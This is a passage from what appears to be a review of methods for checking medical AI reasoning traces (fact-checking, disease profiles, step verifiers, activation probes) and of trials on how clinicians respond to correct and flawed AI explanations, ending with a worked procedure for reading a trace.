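
| Model | False claims caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 83% | 30% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 20% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61% | 8% | 6% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 33% | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 56% | 18% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 Medical 32B | 55% | 24% | 10% |

MedGemma did much better than Gemma, its general counterpart, although about 13% of each model's claims were false. The improvement still amounts to only 15 answers out of 50. A separate judge model's score for MedGemma's correctness also changed little, from 57 out of 100 before checking to 58 after.

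Automatic correction can introduce errors. MedGemma wrongly flagged only about 3% of claims, but 44% of its rewrites of those claims turned a true statement into a false one. It therefore seems safer to show clinicians the flag and the guideline passage than to rewrite the text without telling them.

Small models may gain the most from having their answers checked against guidelines. On AMEGA, an automatically scored test of guideline adherence, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from 20.2 to 24.6 with this fact-checking, but only to 21.0 when it criticized and revised its own answers without it. GPT-4o gained more from revising its own work. A model with little medical knowledge probably needs an outside source to notice its mistakes. The whole process uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone, which is a significant load on a hospital's own hardware.

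Splitting a text into claims can also hide a bad inference. For example, a model might split "Her legs are not swollen, so this is not an embolism" into "her legs are not swollen", which is true, and "she does not have an embolism", which no guideline can confirm or refute. Neither claim contains the mistake, which was to infer the second from the first. If the model instead extracts "normal legs rule out an embolism", a guideline passage could contradict it. If the trace never mentions a diagnosis, there is no claim about it to check. The study also tested finished answers, and a reasoning trace contains many more inferences of this kind.

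### Checking the argument against a disease profile

*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) organizes its checks by disease rather than by sentence. In this approach, proposing a diagnosis creates obligations, such as looking for certain evidence and distinguishing the disease from similar ones. VeriDx stores these obligations in a profile for each disease, which lists the typical presentation, findings for and against, similar diseases, information to ask for, the tests that decide the diagnosis and the conditions for closing the case. Physicians reviewed the profiles, which draw on 2,563 respiratory guidelines and reference documents.

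A language model first extracts the proposed diagnoses, evidence, exclusions and planned tests from the output being checked. VeriDx then matches each diagnosis to a profile by name and labels each obligation satisfied, unresolved or violated. Unrecorded evidence counts as unresolved, never as negative. Clinicians have to make the same distinction when they check an exclusion by hand.

Consider again the woman who became breathless after a knee replacement, with low oxygen, a clear chest X-ray and normal-looking legs. Suppose the trace rules out an embolism because of her legs, diagnoses pneumonia and recommends antibiotics. A simplified profile for pneumonia, made up for this example, might produce these labels:

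| Item in the profile | What the trace contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting finding: low oxygen | Low oxygen, correctly reported | Satisfied |
| Information to ask for: fever, cough, sputum | Nothing about any of them | Unresolved |
| Look-alike to separate: pulmonary embolism | Dismissed because her legs are not swollen | Unresolved |
| Typical picture: shadowing on a chest image | A clear X-ray, with no explanation | Violated |
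| Deciding test: a CT scan of the lung arteries if embolism is possible | No scan requested | Violated |
| Closing the case: no dangerous look-alike remains | A final diagnosis and treatment | Violated |

VeriDx can then make limited changes. Here it could put embolism back on the list, add the scan and postpone the final diagnosis. It can delete a diagnosis only when there is explicit evidence against it. The profile only has to specify that a scan distinguishes the two diseases for the false exclusion to be detected. It doesn't need to include how often patients with an embolism have swollen legs.

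Cao and Chen tested VeriDx on 188 difficult lung cases from real patients. Each case had three stages, and at the second stage the model received results only for the tests it had ordered. The table gives GPT-5.5's scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Revising the differential | Choosing tests | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| VeriDx without profiles | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
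| VeriDx without the check on closing the case | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Full VeriDx | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Full VeriDx, profiles written by specialists | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Most of the gain came from the profiles. Without them, the score for revising the differential fell from 0.68 to 0.36, barely above the score for GPT-5.5 alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 improved by similar amounts. The final diagnosis improved much less than the steps leading to it, so a hospital that measured only final diagnoses would miss most of the benefit.

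These scores describe the output after VeriDx revised it, so they don't show how many faults VeriDx found or how often it raised a false alarm. Language models did the extraction, checking and scoring, so a misreading at one stage could carry through to the next. The scoring also rewarded differentials that covered the key diagnoses and plans that included the required tests, and the profiles supply both. Clinicians wrote the reference answers independently of VeriDx, which makes the comparison fairer, but clinicians' ratings of the revised traces would be stronger evidence.

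VeriDx can also miss a disease that appears in neither the trace nor the matching profiles. If no profile fits a proposed diagnosis, the system may generate a new one, which a physician would need to review before use. VeriDx takes its imaging evidence from what the model wrote about the scan, so if the model misread the scan, the check treats the error as fact. Cao and Chen have tested the method only in respiratory medicine.

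### Scoring steps with a trained verifier

A process reward model, or step verifier, is a language model trained to score each step of a trace. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an outcome reward model gives the whole trace a single score and so cannot locate an error.

In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for medicine. They collected 16 reasoning traces per exam question and had a large language model mark each step correct or incorrect. They gave this model the right answer and passages from medical texts. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict these marks from the question, the passages and the trace, without the right answer.

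The verifier's score for a step is the probability it gives to "correct" rather than "incorrect". A score of 0.9 predicts that the large model would have accepted the step, so it is only as reliable as that model's judgments. The score for a whole trace is its lowest step score, so a trace with steps at 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.85 scores 0.30. *MAPLE* (2026) uses the same rule because a single wrong step may invalidate the conclusion. Under this rule, the longer a correct trace is, the more likely it is to get a low score by mistake. If a verifier wrongly gave low scores to 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, about 30% of seven-step traces with no errors would get a low score (1 − 0.95⁷).

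Some earlier verifiers learned from marks based on how often a model reached the right answer when it continued from each step several times. This method undervalues sound early steps on hard questions, where most continuations fail anyway. On such questions, these marks had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.34 with experts' labels, compared with 0.71 for the marks based on medical texts. The comparison covered 180 steps from only six questions.

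In one example, a trace gave posterior urethral valves, a blockage in the fetus's urinary tract, as the cause of excess amniotic fluid. According to the retrieved passage, the blockage causes too little fluid, and Med-PRM's scores dropped sharply at that step. The error is the same kind of reversal as the distilled student's confusion between diluting and concentrating urine.

Yun and colleagues mainly used the verifier, Med-PRM, to choose between answers. Meerkat-8B, a small medical model, answered MedQA questions correctly 66.7% of the time on average. A majority vote over 64 attempts raised this to 76.0%, and weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores raised it to 80.4%. Most of the gain came from voting, and higher accuracy doesn't show that the verifier recognized false steps.

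Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *MedPRMBench*. They had language models insert errors into copies of sound traces for 6,500 medical questions, and physicians then reviewed the altered copies. One altered trace cites a blood test result that isn't in the case, yet still reaches the right diagnosis. The table shows how several checkers did on the altered traces.

| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps accepted |
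|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.4, given instructions only | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, given instructions only | 75.0% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on similar altered traces | 75.7% | 95.2% |

Med-PRM caught most of the errors but also flagged 60% of the correct steps. If it performed equally well on the distilled student's traces, which the experts estimate contain about 2.3 erroneous and 4.1 correct steps each, it would flag 4.4 of the 6.4 steps. Of the flagged steps, 44% would be wrong, compared with 36% of all steps. A clinician would soon learn to ignore such a warning. This test used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, and a different one might help.

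On the same assumption, the verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained would flag about two steps per trace and be right about 90% of the time. But it was trained on errors inserted the same way as the test errors, and a distilled model's natural mistakes may look different. It caught only 24.7% of errors on a mathematics benchmark, though that is a much bigger change from its training material.

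The share of errors it caught also varied widely by type. It caught 97% of steps that wrongly dismissed alternatives, 86% of those with invented findings and 85% of those that narrowed the differential too far. The rate fell to 67% for altered medical facts and 53% for missing prerequisites, where the trace skips something that a later conclusion depends on. The 67% is a concern because the evidence that distillation makes errors more common is strongest for false medical statements.

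If a developer generates many traces and shows the clinician only the one with the highest score, that trace isn't reliably the best. When Zheng and colleagues selected answers by highest score, accuracy was lower than with a simple majority vote in five of six comparisons.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to spot erroneous steps from the activations at the end of each step. They trained it to predict Kimi-K2.6's labels and tested it on questions that were not in its training data.

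They measured its success with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen erroneous step gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two erroneous steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The erroneous step scores higher in five of the six pairs of an erroneous and a correct step, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

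The probe reached an AUROC of 0.832 for the base student and 0.819 for the distilled one. Part of this performance reflects a step's position in the trace, which a similar probe could detect with an AUROC of 0.96. Another part probably comes from differences between questions. The AUROC was still about 0.60 when the researchers shuffled the error labels among the steps of each question, which should have left nothing to learn about individual steps. A fairer test would compare steps from the same part of the trace.

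The result also depends on the judge. With labels from GLM-4-32B on 500 questions, the AUROC was only 0.71 for the base student and 0.73 for the distilled one. For now, the probe is a research instrument. It learns to predict a judge's labels, including the judge's biases, and gives a risk score without a reason or a source. A hospital could run one only with access to the model's internals, which it would have with an open model on its own computers but not with a typical commercial service.

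### Which errors each tool can catch

| Tool | False exclusion | Missing alternative | Misread chart | Test on a distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact-checking | Only if the extracted claim keeps the inference | No | Yes, if the correct detail is in the question | MedGemma 27B, with no version from before distillation |
| VeriDx | Yes, if a profile covers the disease | Yes, if a profile lists it as a look-alike | Not reliably, and not for a misread image | None |
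| Verifier trained by Zheng and colleagues | 97% of inserted dismissals | 85% of inserted narrowings | 86% of invented findings | None |
| Activation probe | Not measured separately | Not tested | Not measured separately | The same student before and after distillation |

The percentages apply only to inserted errors, and an invented finding is only one way to misread a chart. None of these tools can correct a chart that was already wrong, so a trace that copies an incorrect potassium level from the notes will still pass the check.

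Atomic fact-checking is meant to catch false statements and disease profiles to catch gaps in the argument, so the two complement each other well. A hospital could reasonably try both, with the flags visible and automatic rewriting turned off. Before relying on them for a distilled model, it should run them on traces its own clinicians have already labelled. The 450 steps that two experts labelled for Jiang and colleagues would also be an easy first test for the fact-checker and the verifiers, though VeriDx would need whole traces.

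## How clinicians' decisions change when they read AI explanations

Automatic checks miss some false reasoning steps, so clinicians will still see some. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which clinicians did not catch bad advice by reading the explanation that came with it, although regulators have hoped they would. In most experiments since then, a written explanation made people more likely to follow the AI. This helps when the AI is right, but following wrong advice is harmful and a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny.

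### Radiologists who read step-by-step explanations

The best evidence in favor of written reasoning comes from a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 20 cases each to 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of experience. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three GPT-4 outputs: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

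Radiologists who read the step-by-step explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gain was 5.0 points for those who saw only the diagnosis and 2.5 for those who saw the list, and either gain could be due to chance. The step-by-step group was also right 7.2 points more often than the diagnosis-only group (0.3 to 14.2).

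Part of this advantage may have come from better answers. GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it listed possible diseases, the first was right in 65% of cases. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but the advantage was no longer significant when they included only cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. This check also removed the cases where the format could matter most, so the benefit of the reasoning itself remains uncertain.

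Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4's diagnosis was correct. The table shows the share of cases in which radiologists chose the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, the first disease counts as GPT-4's diagnosis.

| Output | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
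| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time whether they had read a full explanation or almost none, so the reasoning seems to have helped them catch errors only relative to the list of five diseases. Spitzer and colleagues think such a list can look complete and discourage readers from considering other diseases. All these rates come from few cases, since 80% accuracy on 20 cases leaves only four wrong diagnoses.

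The 94.0% matters most for distilled models because they often give a correct answer with false steps. Radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation contained errors than when it was sound. The experiment recorded only their diagnoses, so it can't show whether they noticed the errors or believed them.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured the benefit and harm of AI explanations separately. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 prescribing cases each. The students first gave their view, then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and revised their view. Half the students also saw an explanation. GPT-4o was right 73.4% of the time.

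The explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. They also made students 4.6 points more confident when GPT-4o was wrong. The average effect on accuracy was still positive, because GPT-4o was right more often than not:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

The average effect would shrink with a less accurate model and become negative below about 44% accuracy, which is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss (4.9/11.2).

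Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found larger effects among people without medical training. They asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Seeing only the AI's prediction and confidence level raised accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 when it was wrong. Adding an explanation written by a language model increased the gain by 4.8 points, to 13.4, and the loss by 6.5 points, to 21.1.

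| Readers | Gain from the explanation when the AI was right | Loss when it was wrong | AI accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical students | 6.3 points | 4.9 points | 44% |
| Weaker students who were overconfident | 9.9 points | 2.5 points | 20% |
| Stronger students who were suitably unsure | 3.6 points | 12.4 points | 78% |
| Members of the public judging moles | 4.8 points | 6.5 points | 58% |

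The two student subgroups are small, so their break-even points are rough estimates. Still, the pattern is plausible because stronger students were more likely to be right before seeing the AI's advice, so they had more correct answers to lose when a persuasive explanation supported a wrong one. At GPT-4o's accuracy of 73.4%, explanations left these students slightly worse off on average.

The distilled model in Jiang and colleagues' audit answered 76.3% of MedQA questions correctly but only 57.4% of the harder MedBullets5 cases. If the same effects applied, its explanations would leave the stronger, unsure students' scores almost unchanged on MedQA and lower them by about 3 points on MedBullets5. A hospital therefore can't assume that explanations that help on routine cases will also help on difficult ones.

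### Misleading explanations made of true statements

An explanation can mislead even if most of its statements are true. In the skin experiment, the language model rarely described features that weren't there, but it gave too much weight to ambiguous ones. It explained one harmless but unusual mole as a melanoma because its two halves had different shapes. Asymmetry is a recognized warning sign of melanoma, so a reader without training had little reason to object.

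In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 junior medical students to three equal groups. One group answered 25 exam-style questions without explanations, one with correct explanations and one with misleading explanations, which often used accurate premises to support a wrong conclusion. According to Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, students answered 21% of questions correctly without an explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. Average confidence rose from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale with either kind of explanation.

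A score of 21% is about what guessing would achieve on questions with four or five options, so these students had almost no knowledge they could use to check what they read. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation supported. That option therefore made up about 64% of all the group's answers (0.70 × 91%), compared with about 20% in the group with no explanation.

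It is harder to understand why correct explanations did not help. If students believed most of what they read, correct explanations should have raised their scores by much more than two points. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to an option. Khanna and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both found clear benefits from explanations of right answers, so this trial's evidence of harm is more convincing than its evidence of no benefit.

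### Whether experience protects doctors

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. The physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. It gives a gain of 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

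When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise made the physicians resilient to the AI's errors. But their accuracy started at 11.5%, so it couldn't fall by more than 11.5 points, and it may have started even lower on the images that the AI got wrong. The physicians may have replaced their own wrong diagnoses with the AI's, which would leave their accuracy unchanged.

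A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that experience helps. The students were more likely than the physicians to be right only on images that the AI also got right. Written explanations also gave the physicians a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could be useful because a doctor who knows a diagnosis is doubtful can order a test or ask a colleague.

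Qualified doctors can still do badly when given wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

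Assessors scored the doctors' differential diagnoses, their evidence for and against each disease, and their proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases in the flawed set contained errors, so if the other half were unaffected, scores on the cases with errors fell by about 28 points.

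Part of this gap is help that the second group didn't get. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. However, a short course and the freedom to ignore the AI were not enough for doctors to correct the errors.

The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment resisted wrong advice more often than these results might suggest, perhaps partly because they were working in their own specialty and could check the image for the finding that GPT-4 described. A doctor reading a written case has only the text and general medical knowledge. The errors also differed, since GPT-4 made its own mistakes in the radiology experiment, while the researchers in Pakistan deliberately put errors into half of the cases.

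### Explanations that readers can check

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that differ in how easily a reader can check them. Eighty-five doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with an AI that was right about 70% of them. For each set of 20 images, they saw the AI's suggestion with no explanation, a written explanation, a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI, or both. Three radiologists had rated how accurate each explanation was.

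When the AI was wrong, people who saw only a written explanation were right less often than those who saw only a heat map (by 6.2 percentage points) or both (by 7.3 points). Written explanations were most misleading when they were fairly accurate but the AI's suggestion was wrong. In those cases, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation.

Combining written explanations with heat maps worked best when correct suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions with poor ones. In that case, the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation, while written explanations alone gave no benefit. The combination probably helped because readers could use the heat map to find where on the image to check the written claim. Yet participants rated written explanations as the most useful kind, so their preferences did not reliably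 indicate what helped them.

A citation also lets readers check a claim, but it can persuade them even if they don't open it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When physicians were wrong at first and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if a citation supported it and 34% of the time if none did. When physicians were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 35% of the time if a citation supported the model's answer and 92% of the time if none did.

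These figures come from different questions, so the citations may not account for the whole difference. The figures are still a good reason for caution with the automatic checks described earlier. Those checks attach a guideline passage to each claim, which protects readers only if they compare the two.

### Warnings and ratings

Telling doctors how reliable a recommendation is can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. The numerical rating was the average of ratings by three language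 models from different families.

Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a wide 95% confidence interval (1.4 to 13.9). The gain was about half the loss in the trial of 44 doctors, although the two trials used different models. The doctors saw all the cues together, so the trial can't show whether the traffic light or the benchmark figure helped. The traffic light is the more plausible cause because it rated each case, so only it could direct attention to the flawed recommendations. It will fail if the rating models make the same mistake as the model they are rating, and a green light on a wrong recommendation might make doctors less careful.

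Asking physicians to judge whether to trust an AI may not make their diagnoses more accurate. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a quasi-experiment in which physicians read a patient's history and an AI's list of possible diagnoses. Those who also judged whether to trust the list were no more accurate than those who did not. They overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%, and nothing on the screen showed them that they had.

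Explanations can do more harm when they accompany probabilities. Khanna and colleagues gave some students a single recommendation and others GPT-4o's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. When GPT-4o was wrong, adding an explanation lowered scores by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. They suggest that the explanation made students falsely certain despite the stated uncertainty. The traffic light may have helped where the probabilities did not because it came from other models, whereas GPT-4o wrote its explanations to fit its probabilities.

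### Separate assessments by clinician and AI

Another remedy is to have the clinician and the AI each assess the case before they compare their conclusions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American doctors and a specially instructed GPT-4. One group of doctors wrote their own assessments before seeing GPT-4's, and the other group saw GPT-4's first. For both groups, GPT-4 then summarized where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

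Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when GPT-4 gave the second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. GPT-4 alone scored 87%. The 75% came from the second-opinion group's own answers before they saw GPT-4's, so part of their rise to 82% may come from reconsidering the case. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but doctors who saw GPT-4's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

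Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's suggestion first left final accuracy about the same but worsened results on the images that the AI got wrong. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19.0 points. The two studies are compatible if the best order depends on the AI's accuracy. An early suggestion from a model that scores 87% will usually lead the doctor toward the correct diagnosis, while a less reliable model is safer to consult after the doctor has written down a diagnosis.

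In the second-opinion design, doctors pasted their own assessment into GPT-4 along with the case, and GPT-4 seems to have copied from it. GPT-4's list of diagnoses was meant to be independent, but in a sample of cases it contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when GPT-4 answered first. Its agreement was therefore weak evidence that the doctor was right. The software could avoid this by having GPT-4 assess the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

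Even with this design, the doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of about 146 cases after they consulted GPT-4, and rose in 52. Everett and colleagues inserted no errors, so the results may be too optimistic for a model that is wrong more often.

### Right answers with false reasoning

None of these trials was designed to test a distilled medical model, and none deliberately put errors into a language model's reasoning while leaving its answer right. Faulty reasoning behind a right answer is the main risk with the distilled student, which wrote many false steps even when it answered correctly.

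Two of the experiments did include right answers with faulty explanations, but the AI had made the errors itself. Radiologists accepted right diagnoses with faulty step-by-step explanations 94.0% of the time, as described above. Kayser and colleagues chose their X-ray cases to cover both good and poor explanations. When the AI's suggestion was right but its explanation was relatively inaccurate, people who read a text explanation were right 6.6 percentage points more often than those who saw a heat map. They tended to agree with the AI even when its explanation was poor, which helped them here because the AI was right. Both results suggest that readers often accept an answer without rejecting the bad reasoning that comes with it.

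In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) corrupted an AI's explanations while keeping its recommendations the same. Their system, which is not a language model, recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind each one. They shuffled these factors in ten cases and showed the results to eight clinicians without telling them about the change. The explanations then helped less or did harm, especially for junior doctors. But the measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so a doctor who noticed the faulty explanation and became less confident could also have scored lower. With so few clinicians and cases, the study suggests only that faulty explanations may do harm.

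It is therefore unknown whether clinicians notice or act on the kind of false steps that distilled models write. Most of these trials scored the diagnosis or the choice of treatment, which can miss the harm a false step causes. A doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis along with a false reason for ruling out another disease gets full marks, even if they then skip a test the patient needs or apply the same false reasoning to the next patient.

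A trial could measure how flawed AI explanations affect doctors' decisions. Researchers would give every doctor the same correct answer, randomly assign them to read either sound reasoning or reasoning that wrongly rules out one diagnosis, and record which tests they order. A later case without AI would show whether doctors who read the flawed reasoning had learned its false rule.

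## How to read a reasoning trace in a clinical decision

The procedure below draws on the trials of AI explanations, the step audit of the distilled student and ordinary clinical practice. None of those trials tested a set procedure for reading the explanations. This one takes a few minutes, so it suits a clinic or a ward round better than an emergency.

1. Before opening the model's output, write a short differential that includes any disease that would be dangerous to miss.
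2. Treat the answer and the steps of the trace as separate claims.
3. Compare the findings that the trace cites with the chart.
4. Among the medical claims, start with the steps that rule out a disease, then read those that weigh the remaining diagnoses.
5. Look up any claim that would change the patient's care.
6. Look for a dangerous diagnosis that the trace leaves out.
7. Make the decision and record it on grounds that would hold without the trace.

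### What supports each step

The evidence for writing a differential before reading the model's output is mixed, but doing so is safer with a distilled model of uncertain accuracy. Clinicians should also keep their list out of the prompt so that the model can't copy it. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, describes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper's argument that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out.

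In the step audit, the distilled student model often wrote false steps even when its answer was right, which supports judging the answer separately from the trace. A clinician can reject a reason in the trace and still accept the diagnosis. No one has tested whether reading traces this way improves decisions.

Checking the chart is standard practice, and the trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan shows why it matters when reading AI advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the trial's cases, a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease. The altered AI advice proposed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electromyogram (a test of the muscles' electrical activity) that the doctors had never received. Anyone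 who looked for that test in the case file would have found the error without knowing any neurology. The trial did not measure whether telling doctors to check the file would have helped.

General alertness is a poor substitute for a deliberate check. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) cites a study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. About 13% of the clinicians caught none, and the group did no better when the stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and senior doctors may do better.

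The main reason to read a trace's exclusions first is that a false one can stop a clinician from ordering a test, whereas a false remark about a mechanism may change nothing. The error rate of exclusions is a lesser reason. No trial has compared this reading order with reading from top to bottom.

A claim is worth looking up if its opposite would change the test, drug, dose or urgency. Ashoo separates three questions about a claim with a citation: whether the source exists and contains the claim, whether the model interpreted it correctly, and whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and fits this patient. The first takes a minute or two to answer, and the others can take much longer.

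Looking things up matters most outside a clinician's own specialty, which is where many clinicians use AI. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a study of 952,008 American clinicians who used one AI reference tool. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of their questions fell outside their own field. A clinician asking such a question may not recognize a false exclusion and may write a poor differential in the first step.

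Looking for a diagnosis that the trace omits follows the clinical convention of considering dangerous possibilities before settling on a common one. This search would still be necessary if the step-error rate were low, because the step audit could not detect omissions. Recording independent grounds for a decision is mainly a professional duty, and no trial has tested whether it makes diagnoses more accurate.

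### A worked case

In this invented case, a 72-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes has had pain and stiffness in both shoulders and hips for four weeks. The stiffness lasts more than an hour each morning. Her ESR, a blood marker of inflammation, is 68 mm/h, well above normal. Her HbA1c, which reflects her average blood sugar over the past few months, is 8.5%. The notes record that she has no headache or swollen joints, but do not mention her jaw, scalp or vision.

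Her doctor writes down rheumatoid arthritis and polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease that causes this kind of stiffness. The doctor adds three dangerous possibilities: giant cell arteritis, infection and cancer. Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness, often occurs with polymyalgia rheumatica. The doctor then opens the model's output, which gives the right answer, polymyalgia rheumatica, after seven steps.

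| Step in the trace | What the doctor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She has had four weeks of pain and morning stiffness in both shoulders and hips. | Compares it with the notes | Correct |
| 2. Her ESR of 68 indicates inflammation. | Compares it with the laboratory result | Correct |
| 3. Rheumatoid arthritis is less likely because she has no swollen joints. | Checks the examination and asks whether the conclusion is too strong | Reasonable, because the step lowers the probability without ruling the disease out |
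| 4. She has no headache, so giant cell arteritis is ruled out. | Looks up how often patients with the disease have no headache, then asks about her jaw, scalp and vision | False exclusion |
| 5. Her diabetes is well controlled, with an HbA1c of 5.8%, so prednisone carries little risk. | Compares it with the laboratory result, 8.5% | Misquoted finding |
| 6. Relief within days of starting prednisone will confirm polymyalgia rheumatica. | Looks up which other diseases improve on prednisone | Overstated association |
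| 7. The diagnosis is polymyalgia rheumatica, and she should start prednisone at 15 mg a day. | Accepts the diagnosis but reconsiders the plan | Right answer, unsafe plan |

The doctor reads the steps in the order of the procedure. Checking the chart takes seconds and shows that the model swapped the digits of the HbA1c in step 5. The doctor turns next to step 4 because it rules out giant cell arteritis, which is on the doctor's own list. A substantial minority of patients with the disease have no headache, so the absence of one is weak evidence against it. The doctor then asks about what the notes leave open, and the patient mentions that for the past week her jaw has ached when she chews, which is a well-known symptom of giant cell arteritis.

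Step 6 starts from a real association, since polymyalgia rheumatica usually improves quickly on low-dose prednisone. But other inflammatory diseases, including rheumatoid arthritis, can improve too, so relief could reassure the doctor while a different disease continues.

The trace also leaves out infection and cancer, both of which can cause aching and a high ESR. Prednisone could worsen an undetected infection. The doctor asks about fever, night sweats and weight loss, examines her, and adds blood tests to look for other causes.

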